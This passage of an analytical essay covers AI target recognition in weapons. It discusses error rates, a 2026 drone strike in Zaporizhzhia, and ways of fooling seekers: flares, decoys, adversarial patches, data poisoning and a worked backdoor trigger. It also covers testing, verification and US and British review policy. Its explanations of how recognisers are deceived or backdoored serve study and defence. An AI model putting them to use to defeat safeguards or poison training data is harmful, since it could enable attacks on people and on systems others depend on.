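Drawing a small area can still prevent many such mistakes. Suppose a recogniser finds 90% of tanks and labels 5% of civilian vehicles as tanks. In a large area with three tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, it reports about 2.7 real tanks and 10 false ones, so 79% of its reports are wrong. If the planner draws a smaller area with the same three tanks but only ten civilian vehicles, the share of wrong reports drops to 16%. This works only while the planner's information is current, since a bus can drive into the area after launch.

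A rule that prefers the most valuable target can make mistakes more likely. Suppose a drone sees 20 lorries and one tank, and its recogniser has a 1% chance of labelling each lorry as an air-defence system. The chance that at least one lorry gets this label is 18%. If air-defence systems rank above tanks, the drone will attack a mislabelled lorry even though it has recognised the tank correctly.

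The Swedish trial did not measure how often such failures occur. Its only attempt succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. The pilot also had a working link to the drone as a safeguard. Armies want these systems for use under heavy jamming, when the drone would not have that link.

Drones struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian investigators believe that Russian operators programmed them to fly to a particular site, such as a petrol station, where the software picked the final target, such as a propane tank. One of the drones killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first documented civilian deaths from such a system.

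The investigators found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and said that the code showed which kinds of objects the software could recognise. These findings are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but weaker evidence that the software selected what it hit. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the drone crashed into a wall, which it could also have done by just following its programmed course. If the investigators are right about the programming, a person had chosen a petrol station in a city as the place to attack, and software that recognised objects perfectly would have found the station's propane tanks.

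## Deliberate deception of hand-written and trained recognisers

A recogniser in a weapon has to work against people who benefit from its mistakes. Soldiers and aircrews fooled sensors long before anyone trained a neural network, and they still use many of the old methods.

### Flares and dummy launchers

Early heat-seeking missiles steered towards the hottest object in view, normally a jet engine. An aircraft could protect itself by dropping flares, which burn at least as hot as engine exhaust. A seeker that followed a flare was working as designed, because it selected targets only by heat.

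Designers responded by adding criteria. A flare slows quickly after it leaves the aircraft, and its mix of infrared wavelengths differs from an engine's, so a newer seeker can check motion and wavelength as well as heat. JAPCC, a NATO centre for air power, cites China's FN-6, a shoulder-fired missile whose digital seeker can reject flares. Each added criterion makes a convincing flare harder to build but, as with sensor-fuzed shells, can also exclude real targets, such as an aircraft that suddenly changes its engine power.

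An opponent can also exploit the way a seeker calculates a target's direction, and attacks designed against an algorithm in this way are older than trained models. In many early seekers, a spinning disc chopped the incoming heat into pulses, and a circuit calculated the direction from their timing. In the 1970s an American company developed a lamp that emits its own infrared pulses, which make the circuit calculate the wrong direction.

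Decoy vehicles work on the same principle as flares. Taipei Times (2011) reports that the Serbian army used inflatable ones during NATO's bombing in 1999. During Ukraine's operation in the Kursk region, Russian forces lost sight of a Ukrainian rocket launcher, thought a drone had found it again among some trees, and fired a $3 million missile at the target. Kyiv Post cites a Czech blogger who identified the target as an inflatable copy.

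Better sensors make it harder to deceive recognisers with decoys. *UK sends Ukraine "Ikea-style" flat-packed decoys to mislead Russians* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports that Russian drones and satellites can now tell traditional inflatables from real equipment, and that Britain has supplied more lifelike dummies. Decoy makers keep adding features to imitate, as seeker designers keep adding criteria to check. Some Chinese-made decoys also imitate a vehicle's heat and radio emissions, according to *РФ закупила в Китаї надувних макетів військової техніки на $120 млн* (Internetua, 2026).

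### Small changes with a large effect

A trained model can also give a wrong answer about an object that looks unchanged to a person. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first showing that invisible changes to an image could make a convolutional network give a wrong label with high confidence. Researchers call an image changed in this way an adversarial example.

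The truck-and-car classifier described earlier computes z = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ from scaled length and brightness, and outputs "truck" if z is above zero. A truck 6.4 metres long and of average brightness has x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0, so z is 0.6. Suppose an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.2. The gradient gives the change in z per unit change in each feature, and here it consists of the two weights, 3 and 0.5. Both are positive, so lowering both features by 0.2 reduces z the most, by 0.7 to −0.1, and the output becomes "car". Lowering the length and raising the brightness by the same amounts would leave z at 0.1, and the output would still be "truck".

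With two features, the change has to be fairly large, but an image has thousands of pixels, and tiny changes to them can add up. Suppose a linear classifier takes 10,000 pixels as input, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and somebody changes every pixel by 2% of the brightness range. If every change has the sign that lowers the score for "truck", the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, enough to reduce 73% confidence in "truck" to 27%. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by only 0.02. A classifier can therefore tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail when somebody chooses equally small changes to mislead it.

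A neural network behaves almost linearly for small enough changes to its input. Someone with a copy of the network can compute the gradient with respect to the pixels by working backward through the layers, as is done for the weights in training.

This arithmetic does not require training, so someone who knew a template matcher's stored images could also calculate a change that would deceive it. But if a tank image fits its template exactly, it has to be moved halfway towards the truck template before the squared error favours the truck, and a person would probably notice a change that large. Real images fit less well, so the margin is smaller in practice, but there is no comparable guarantee for an ordinary network.

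### Printed patterns photographed from above

An attacker in the field usually can't edit the image inside a drone, so a physical attack has to change the scene. Its effect has to survive printing, changes in distance and light, and capture by the camera.

Du and colleagues tested this with a neural-network car detector. They calculated patterns, printed them, and placed them on the roofs of cars or on the ground around them. Then they filmed the cars from a building 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. In the street below the building, the detector's scores fell as follows:

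| Pattern | Reduction in edited pictures | Reduction outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated, on the roof | 71% | 66–80% |
| Calculated, around the car | 81% | 25–57% |
| Random, on the roof | 29% | not tested |
| Random, around the car | 22% | not tested |

The roof pattern kept its effect outdoors, but the pattern around the car lost much of it. In a car park filmed by the drone, roof patterns reduced the scores of three cars by 25%, 49% and 79%, compared with an average reduction of 88% in edited pictures.

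Lowering the detector's score for a car doesn't always hide it. If the score is normally 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the car is still detected after a 25% reduction but not after a 70% reduction. The researchers printed no random patterns for comparison, so some of the outdoor effect may come simply from covering the roof. They also had favourable conditions, with full access to the detector and patterns designed on pictures of the same two places.

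Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, reach the same conclusion about placement, but their outdoor figures are those of Du and colleagues, so the two papers count as one outdoor test. Their tests on edited pictures help to separate the effect of calculating a pattern from the effect of simply covering part of the vehicle. The detector's average precision was 56% on unaltered pictures, 20% with a random pattern on the roof and 6% with a calculated one. The random pattern therefore produced almost three quarters of the drop that the calculated one did. Simulated bad weather, with no pattern, lowered average precision to 34%.

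*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which the attack failed completely. The researchers, most of them at RAND, fixed printed patterns to a jeep and placed others along its route through the Californian desert. A drone filmed the jeep in 22 sequences, mostly from about 120 metres. No printed pattern worked as intended in any frame, although patterns inserted digitally into the desert pictures did. Size seems to have been the main problem. Even in a purely digital test, shrinking the pattern or the picture to 89.5% of its size removed the effect.

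The two results are compatible because Du and colleagues prepared for a known place and height, while Hartnett and colleagues designed their patterns on other image collections and mostly skipped a standard step for making them robust. A military attacker would rarely know the height, angle and camera of the next drone.

In close-range tests, the effect of an adversarial patch can fade quickly when the camera's position changes. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports the strongest results with the camera 1 to 1.5 metres away and directly in front, and weaker ones from 30 degrees to the side. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports strong effects from several angles and distances, but its tests used model aircraft.

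Changing the detector or sensor can also weaken the attack. Du and colleagues note that patterns made for one detector often work poorly against another, and Woo and Lee cite evidence that differences in how cameras process images matter a great deal. An infrared camera may not record a printed colour pattern at all, because it measures heat.

For radar, the evidence comes entirely from simulation. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, found no published attack validated with a real radar in flight. In their own simulation, the attacker had full knowledge of one recognition network but did not know the radar's direction, and metal reflectors on and near a vehicle made the network fail 69.1% of the time. The reflectors' bright echoes would also disturb a template matcher, so this figure doesn't show that networks are more vulnerable.

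### Poisoned training data

Someone who can add examples to a training set can build a mistake into the model before anyone uses it. This is called data poisoning.

Suppose the truck-and-car classifier has a third feature, x₃, which is 1 if a vehicle has a certain mark on its roof and 0 otherwise. A saboteur adds pictures of marked trucks, labelled "car", to the training data. To fit them, the optimiser gives x₃ a large negative weight, say −8. A 9-metre truck with a brightness of 6 normally scores 4.75, which gives 99% confidence that it is a truck. With the mark, the score drops to −3.25, and the classifier is 96% confident that it is a car. The mark is a shortcut like the grass around the tanks in MSTAR, but the saboteur introduced it deliberately. Ordinary tests don't reveal it because no vehicle in them has the mark.

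A saboteur could also write the rule "if marked, answer car" into hand-written code, but a reviewer could find that line. Adding a false reference image to a template library is closer to poisoning training data, but an analyst can check 720 templates one by one, which isn't practical with 800,000 training frames. Even a careful analyst might miss poisoned images that resemble ordinary labelling mistakes.

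The enemy may be able to poison the training data without having access to it, because wartime training sets consist largely of pictures of enemy equipment and the enemy decides what to leave in view. If labellers mistake inflatable tanks for real ones, the next model learns to identify inflatables as tanks. Rapid retraining helps in other ways but leaves less time to catch such mistakes. There seem to be no public reports of a poisoned military recogniser, although a successful case would be hard to notice.

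### Marines in a cardboard box

People can fool a trained model without mathematics. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test of a person detector from DARPA's Squad X programme (summarised in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*). A squad of US Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach and touch it undetected.

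All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Phil Root, a DARPA official, said observers could hear the pair in the box "giggling the whole time".

The Marines deliberately changed the conditions by behaving in ways missing from the training data. They had no copy of the model and calculated nothing. A person might overlook the small changes made in a calculated attack, but anyone watching would have noticed a box moving across a field. A simple hand-written motion detector might have detected the box too, though it would also have reacted to branches in the wind.

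Developers can add somersaults and boxes to the training data, which should make those particular tricks work less often. They can also retrain the model on the patterns used in a calculated attack, but an attacker who obtains the new model can calculate new ones.

Eight successes in one day are also compatible with a detection probability of up to about 31% for such tricks. Scharre himself said the result did not represent the technology of 2023.

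Russian trucks painted with zebra stripes are a recent example. Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* (June 2026) that the paint could hide vehicles from AI-equipped Ukrainian drones, but only for a short time. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes make trucks look unlike the classifier's training images. He expects any one design to have "a brief shelf life", because developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of striped vehicles. After that, the stripes might make a truck easier to recognise, since few other objects on a road have them.

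TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones* (2026) reports that Russia had earlier changed the appearance of parked aircraft to try to confuse weapons that compare a target with a stored image. Template matching and trained models can thus both fail when a target's surface changes. None of these reports includes a measurement of the paint's effect.

### What defences achieve

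Several defences search the image for a suspicious pattern and remove it before the detector runs. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested such defences on 540 phone pictures of a printed pattern. Without a defence, the detector's average precision rose from 60% with the camera right at the pattern to 85% at nine metres, so distance alone removed much of the effect. Two of the defences also worked well on the printed pattern.

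A third, called PAD, had done well in digital tests but did worse than many others on the real pictures. It found and removed the patterns, but it also tended to mistake people for patterns, and removing a person from the image has the same result as a successful attack. Camouflage nets and unit markings might cause similar mistakes on a battlefield, but the phone pictures could not show this.

Woo and Lee suggest comparing successive video frames, among other defences, but did not test any of them. If a pattern had an independent 80% chance of hiding a vehicle in each frame, it would hide it in ten frames in a row only 11% of the time. Successive frames are very similar, however, so comparing them would help less unless the drone moved far enough to change the vehicle's angle or size in the image. The desert test suggests that running a detector at several image sizes could also help, at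 least until an attacker designs a pattern for all of them.

Developers can also use calculated patterns in adversarial training, but this protects best against the kinds of pattern they included.

A second type of sensor helps against both patterns and dummies. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) says the stripes' effect depends partly on whether a drone combines its ordinary camera with a thermal one, and whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature. But a second camera adds cost and weight to a cheap drone, and a warm dummy may look real on both cameras.

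### Cheap decoys

Hartnett and colleagues argue that calculated patterns deserve attention only if they work about as well as simple camouflage and decoys. By that standard, decoys seem to be the larger practical problem today. They require no knowledge of the enemy's model and can also fool people and hand-written algorithms.

An inflatable dummy aircraft costs only a few hundred dollars, according to Martelli (2026) in *Aerei e carri armati gonfiabili comprati dalla Cina*. Internetua reports that since the start of the full-scale invasion Russia has imported about $120 million of Chinese goods under the customs code that makers of inflatable decoys use.

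Miller (2026) reports in *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* that Russian forces have also put mannequins of soldiers in trenches. In December 2026, Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons placed in plain view near well-hidden real ones. A recogniser may then find the dummy and miss the real weapon. Suppose an area holds 20 real launchers and 60 dummies, and a recogniser reports 90% of each. Only a quarter of its reports would be of real launchers, even if it never mistook a tree or a shed for a launcher.

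Airborne decoys can be expensive for the defender. Édouard Maurin, who served in Ukraine and now runs a company that develops decoys, cites media reports in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) that about half of the drones in Russian attacks have been unarmed decoys with a radar echo close to that of an armed drone. He writes that each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

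If half the drones in a 100-drone attack were decoys, a defender who fired one $500,000 missile at each drone would spend $25 million shooting at decoys worth at most $500,000 in total. Using Ukraine's $2,500 interceptor drones against the same decoys would cost $125,000. A cheaper interceptor can therefore help as much as a better recogniser.

No one knows how often decoys fool trained models in combat. Maurin calls the effect on automated classifiers a proposal and "not an observed result". He also points out that a model trained on confirmed decoys can learn to label them.

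Patterns calculated to deceive a recogniser could become more useful if armies put the same recogniser in thousands of drones. Published attacks are often designed for an attacker who has a copy of the model, which is difficult to get from a headquarters but might be recoverable from a crashed drone. Ukrainian investigators have already examined the code of the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia. If the model were updated, an attacker would have to test the pattern again and might have to wait for another crash to get the new version.

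## Testing, correcting and approving a system whose rules nobody wrote

An update that forces an attacker to start again also gives the weapon's owner a new, untested model. Engineers have long checked software that lives depend on, but most of their methods assume that somebody wrote its rules for a reason and that a second person can read them.

### Requirements and review

Developers of safety-critical software start from written requirements, such as "label an object a truck if it is longer than 6 metres". A reviewer traces each requirement to the code that implements it, and each line of code back to a requirement. A line that matches no requirement may be a mistake or sabotage. The reviewer can also question the requirement, as the Royal Air Force board did with Patriot's criteria, though only after the accident.

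For a trained recogniser, the requirement can describe only the result, for instance that it should find 90% of trucks with at most one false alarm per square kilometre. No one can trace the weight of 0.5 that the truck-and-car classifier gives to brightness back to a requirement. The training images are part of the specification, because they determine what the model will treat as a truck. The reviewer therefore has to examine the images and labels and look for missing cases, such as trucks in snow. A list of the conditions in which the army expects to use the model helps a lot, because missing cases are hard to notice from the images alone.

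Software that advises commanders has changed in the same way. Wood and colleagues describe early decision-support programs, in use since the 1970s, as intricate decision trees to which experts gradually added knowledge. Developers are increasingly training such programs on data.

### What code coverage measures

Code coverage is the share of a program that the tests have run. For the most critical software on airliners, the usual standard, DO-178C, asks for more than running every line. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The engineer's rule for trucks has three conditions (longer than 6 metres, longer than 5 metres, brightness above 7), and four tests are enough:

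| Length | Brightness | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 m | 6 | Truck |
| 5.5 m | 6 | Car |
| 5.5 m | 8 | Truck |
| 4.5 m | 8 | Car |

From each row to the next, exactly one condition changes, and the answer changes with it.

Full coverage doesn't prove the rule correct. If a programmer typed 6.4 instead of 6, the code would still pass all four tests. Engineers therefore also test just below and just above each threshold, say at 5.9 and 6.1 metres. They know which values to test because the threshold is in the requirement.

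The code of a neural network is mostly a few loops that multiply, add and apply a simple function, which in many networks replaces negative numbers with zero. Processing a single image produces thousands of positive and negative numbers, so it runs nearly every line and both outcomes of that function. A tester could therefore report almost complete code coverage after one image. The coverage would be the same if the weights were replaced with those of a network that tells cats from dogs.

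Coverage still helps find ordinary bugs, such as those in the code that loads and scales the image. Researchers have also tried counting how many of a network's units the tests activate. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that raising this number did not improve the tests and could even make them find fewer defects.

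### How many trials are enough

Without rules to read, testers have to rely mainly on counting failures. If a system fails in a share p of cases, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If they accept some failures, they need more trials for the same conclusion. The last column shows how often a system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, twice as good as required, would pass:

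| Failures allowed | Trials needed to support a rate below 1% | Chance that the better system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | 22% |
| 1 | about 475 | 31% |
| 2 | about 630 | 39% |
| 5 | about 1,050 | 57% |

This good system would fail the shortest test almost four times out of five. A manufacturer with a good product should want a longer test, but each trial may use up a flight or a missile.

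The trials also have to be independent. If 300 images come from ten flights, and the images from each flight are nearly identical, they count for little more than ten trials. Ten successes support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26%.

The result holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. Suppose all 300 trials took place in desert, and the army then uses the system in snow 10% of the time. If the system failed every time in snow, its overall failure rate could be almost 11%, but the desert results would be the same.

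This arithmetic also applies to hand-written algorithms, but their engineers often have other evidence. A radar engineer can derive a false alarm rate from a formula and confirm it at a few noise levels, and DSMAC's planners could forecast reliability from a photograph. Engineers have no such theory for predicting a network's accuracy in one kind of surroundings from its accuracy in another, and in Shaya's tests accuracy fell from 97% to 23% in new scenes. Testers may therefore need separate trials for each combination of conditions. Five kinds of surroundings, four seasons and three viewing angles make 60 combinations, or 18,000 trials at 300 each. Recorded or simulated images make that many trials practical, if the images are realistic.

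Reviewers can use the same formula on training data. If they check 300 labels at random and find no mistakes, probably fewer than about 1% of all labels are wrong. This check is reasonable for detecting careless labelling but very poor for detecting sabotage. If somebody has planted 100 poisoned images among 800,000, a random sample of 300 has less than a 4% chance of including any of them.

### Correcting one mistake

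If the hand-written rule keeps labelling vans as trucks, the engineer might raise the first threshold from 6 to 6.5 metres. The label can then change only for objects between those lengths with a brightness of 7 or less. The engineer can look up every recorded object in that range and be certain that the others are unaffected.

Retraining has no such boundary. Suppose the trained classifier, with weights of 3 for length and 0.5 for brightness, labels a van 6.4 metres long with a brightness of 8 as a truck. If the developer trains it further on this one example, using the same update rule as before, its answer changes to "car" after seven steps. The weights are then 2.91 and −0.18, and the constant has dropped from 0 to −0.45. But the classifier now also gives the answer "car" for a truck 6.2 metres long and of average brightness, which it used to get right. The weight for brightness has also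 become negative, so brightness now counts as evidence against a truck.

A competent developer would retrain on the van picture together with the original 1,000 examples, not on that picture alone. This limits the damage, but every weight can still change, and a higher overall score can hide new mistakes. If the old model gets 900 of 1,000 test images right and the new one gets 920, the new model may have corrected 50 mistakes and made 30 new ones. If most of those 30 images show ambulances, the update has made the weapon more dangerous.

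Developers can find such cases with a regression test, in which they run both models on the same collection of old images and examine every answer that changed. This requires few resources, but the collection becomes less useful as a test if developers also use it to choose between models. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials in a row. If developers try 20 such models, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes every trial is 63%. Somebody therefore has to withhold some images from the developers and replace them from time to time.

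The need to test each retrained model with fresh trials limits how much the Navy gains from retraining its mine recognisers in a week or two. An organisation that updated a model weekly and wanted 300 fresh trials for each update would need 15,600 trials a year.

Sometimes a hand-coded check outside the model is the better correction. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes an experiment in which AI took 10 seconds to produce a plan of attack that took a person 16 minutes. But some plans were not viable, such as those that used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. A programmer can block that mistake with one line of code and test it like any other software. Ryan Tseng of Shield AI similarly recommends keeping complex AI on aircraft separate from flight control and other critical systems.

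A written check works only if a person can describe the mistake in terms the computer can measure, such as cloud cover. A check like "reject the target if the tank is really a tractor" would not work, because applying it would require a better recogniser.

### Proofs about networks

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in some range, including inputs nobody tested. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of small networks, each with five inputs and 300 units, from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. They proved, for example, that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Their program also found an input that violated a different property, which is as useful to an engineer as a proof. Allen's guide was therefore slightly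 too pessimistic in 2020 when it called formal verification unavailable for machine learning.

The simplest proofs carry ranges of input values, instead of single values, through the calculation. The truck-and-car classifier gives a 7-metre truck of average brightness a score of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If measurement errors can change each scaled feature by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 1.15. That is above zero, so this one calculation proves that the answer is "truck" for every measurement in the range.

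In a network with several layers, this method can produce ranges that are too wide. Suppose two units always output the same number, between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other and adds 0.5, so the result is always 0.5. A program that tracks only ranges calculates that the result lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and can't prove that it is positive. If the program divides the original range into four equal parts and treats each separately, it finds that the result lies between 0.25 and 0.75, which proves that it is positive. But a network of 300 units that can each be on or off has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verification programs can rule out most of them together, though hard cases may still take hours or days.

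Later programs can handle image networks with millions of weights, but mostly for very small changes to the pixels. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a different method, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. This gives a guarantee that holds with very high probability. On a large collection of photographs, the method guaranteed a correct answer for 49% of the images against any change up to a certain total size. That is a change of about 0.13% of the brightness range per pixel value if spread evenly over all 150,000 values.

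Such guarantees help against an attacker who makes tiny calculated changes to an image, but they don't cover a tank that turns by ten degrees or stands beside a tree, because this changes the pixels far more. The deeper obstacle is that verification needs a precise specification. An engineer can write down what "near and approaching from the left" means for a network with five inputs, but nobody has a formula for the set of all images that contain a tank. So although formal verification has made real progress since 2020, a recogniser still has to be tested on images.

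Civil aviation is developing a standard for trained components, because tracing every line of code to a requirement does not work for weights. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the industry's technical standards, have had a joint group on the subject since 2019. Its standard, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, was still a draft in 2025. The first version covers models whose weights stop changing before use. Developers following it would define the operating conditions and specify and check their data much as they would software. Weapons are outside its scope, but defence companies that also build airliners are likely to use its methods.

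### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. Under the original definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after a person switches it on.

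The directive does not ban any type of weapon, as Lawfare, a website on law and security, points out. It requires weapons to be tested realistically and to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or very heavy attacks.

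The review depends on how independently the weapon acts, not on whether it was trained. A new weapon that attacked whatever matched three hand-written criteria could need the review, while a trained recogniser like Maven's would not if a person decided whether to attack, however often the recogniser was wrong. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of a weapon system should change to cover the whole chain from sensor to strike. This would close a gap, because an officer who approves a recommendation every few seconds may add little judgement, but it would also send far more software to the same few reviewers.

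For trained models, the rule on modifications matters most. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the reviewers approved. Retraining a desert-trained seeker on arctic images, or adding a new class of vehicle, could require a new review. Retraining it on better images of the same tanks in the same desert is harder to classify, because every weight could change even though the code would stay the same.

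Nobody could update a weapon within a week if each retraining needed two senior reviews. Without any such reviews, a long series of small updates could produce a weapon that no reviewer had approved, although the directive would still require new testing after changes, including regression tests of safety features. Reviewers could instead approve a plan for updates in advance, with fixed limits on what may change and tests that each new version must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI.

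On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December there seem to be no public reports of a new version, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

### Who does the testing

The Pentagon has written guidance for testing trained systems. A December 2024 manual covers operational tests, in which ordinary troops use AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. A February 2025 guidebook covers the earlier tests during development. The shortage of people to apply this guidance is a bigger weakness than the guidance itself.

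The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the operational tests of major weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would add to the office's duties by requiring it to ensure that autonomous weapons work in realistic environments against enemies who adapt, which is expensive to test. The draft would also write the existing review into law and create a collection of data on failures and near misses. In the summer, Liang described the draft's chances of final passage as uncertain.

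GAO has criticised the Pentagon's testing more generally. Its December 2025 report made 13 recommendations to improve test policy and get weapons to troops faster, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts.

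The sample is small: if the ten projects were chosen at random from the more than 300 under way, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 12% to 74%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, and most had at least begun to follow the principles. It may even be a good sign that six teams had identified risks, because a team that finds none may not have looked. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because a trained model can become less accurate when the enemy changes its equipment, and without monitoring this may go unnoticed.

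Hegseth said in January that moving too slowly carries greater risks than "the impacts of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports milestones on the commander, careers in robotics, guidance for the forces and legal powers to buy equipment, but none on testing.

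### Legal review, and the British approach

Lawyers also review new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon's use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol, but the Pentagon has required its own legal reviews since 1974.

The lawyers have to check, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a particular military target, since an indiscriminate weapon is illegal. For a sensor-fuzed shell, they can read the criteria and consider which civilian objects would meet them. For a trained seeker, they need error rates from tests in the places where the army intends to use it. The share of wrong attacks also depends on how many civilian vehicles are nearby, so the lawyers may have to approve the weapon with limits on where and when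 soldiers can use it. They may also have to review it again if retraining changes the error rates.

Britain is a party to the protocol and carries out Article 36 reviews, but it has no close equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its 2022 defence AI policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". JSP 936, a directive from November 2024, applies to AI throughout the Ministry of Defence and makes named senior officers responsible for it in each part of the ministry. It would therefore cover a trained recogniser that only advises analysts, but it might miss a weapon with hand-written algorithms that nobody calls AI, which the American definition could include.

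### Whether the existing rules suffice

Supporters of the existing rules can point out that the law of war applies to every weapon, and that Directive 3000.09 applies whether engineers wrote the targeting criteria or trained a model to learn them. Rules for "AI" in general would fit badly, because a language model that drafts plans fails in different ways from a tank recogniser. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, accepts that people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, but recommends updating the definitions rather than replacing them. The Senate committee also chose to build on the existing review.

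Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revised directive still allows officials to waive some reviews and leaves key terms ambiguous. The Senate draft tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" more precisely, for example by requiring a way to stop the weapon and fail-safe manual control. Those requirements suit a drone with a working communications link better than one designed to fight under jamming.

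Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) suggests that meaningful safeguards are unlikely to last, citing the Pentagon's refusal in February to accept limits that the AI company Anthropic wanted on military use. But that dispute was about which uses a supplier may forbid, so it is only indirect evidence of how carefully the Pentagon tests its weapons.

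Direct evidence is scarce. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had gone through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Publishing the number of reviews, rejections and waivers each year would reveal little to an enemy, though there are good reasons to keep the details secret. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the review is strict or just a formality.

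The strongest objection comes from Kuntz (2025), who argues in *Artificial Intelligence And War* that the Pentagon has no department-wide tools for predicting how accurate an algorithm will be in combat, although single programmes sometimes have excellent measures. Principles such as "reliable" and "traceable" don't help a commander decide whether to switch on a network that detects and attacks hundreds of vehicles. If 300 successful trials support an error rate below 1%, and such a network then attacks 1,000 objects, up to ten of the attacks could be mistakes even if the battle resembles the tests. Kuntz recommends that several combat commands and the Pentagon's AI office each develop prediction tools for a few years, after which the secretary would choose the best.

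The directive's principles seem adequate for weapons that use trained models. But to apply them, officials need error rates for each set of conditions, which a better definition of autonomy would not provide. The testing office that should supply those rates is shrinking.

### Who answers for an error

NSPM-11 leaves commanders at every level personally accountable for meeting its obligations, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). This is an old principle, and it works best if commanders can know what their weapons will do. When a hand-written rule fails, investigators can look for the person who set a limit too wide and ask why. A trained model's mistake may result from missing images, careless labels, a poor choice of model or a test in the wrong season. These may be the work of different people who all did roughly what their instructions required.

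The 2012 directive listed human error, malfunctions and "software coding errors" among the possible causes of failure. A recogniser can mistake a tractor for a tank without containing any coding error. If everyone involved can then show that they did their own part correctly, the commander may be the only person left to blame, or there may be nobody.

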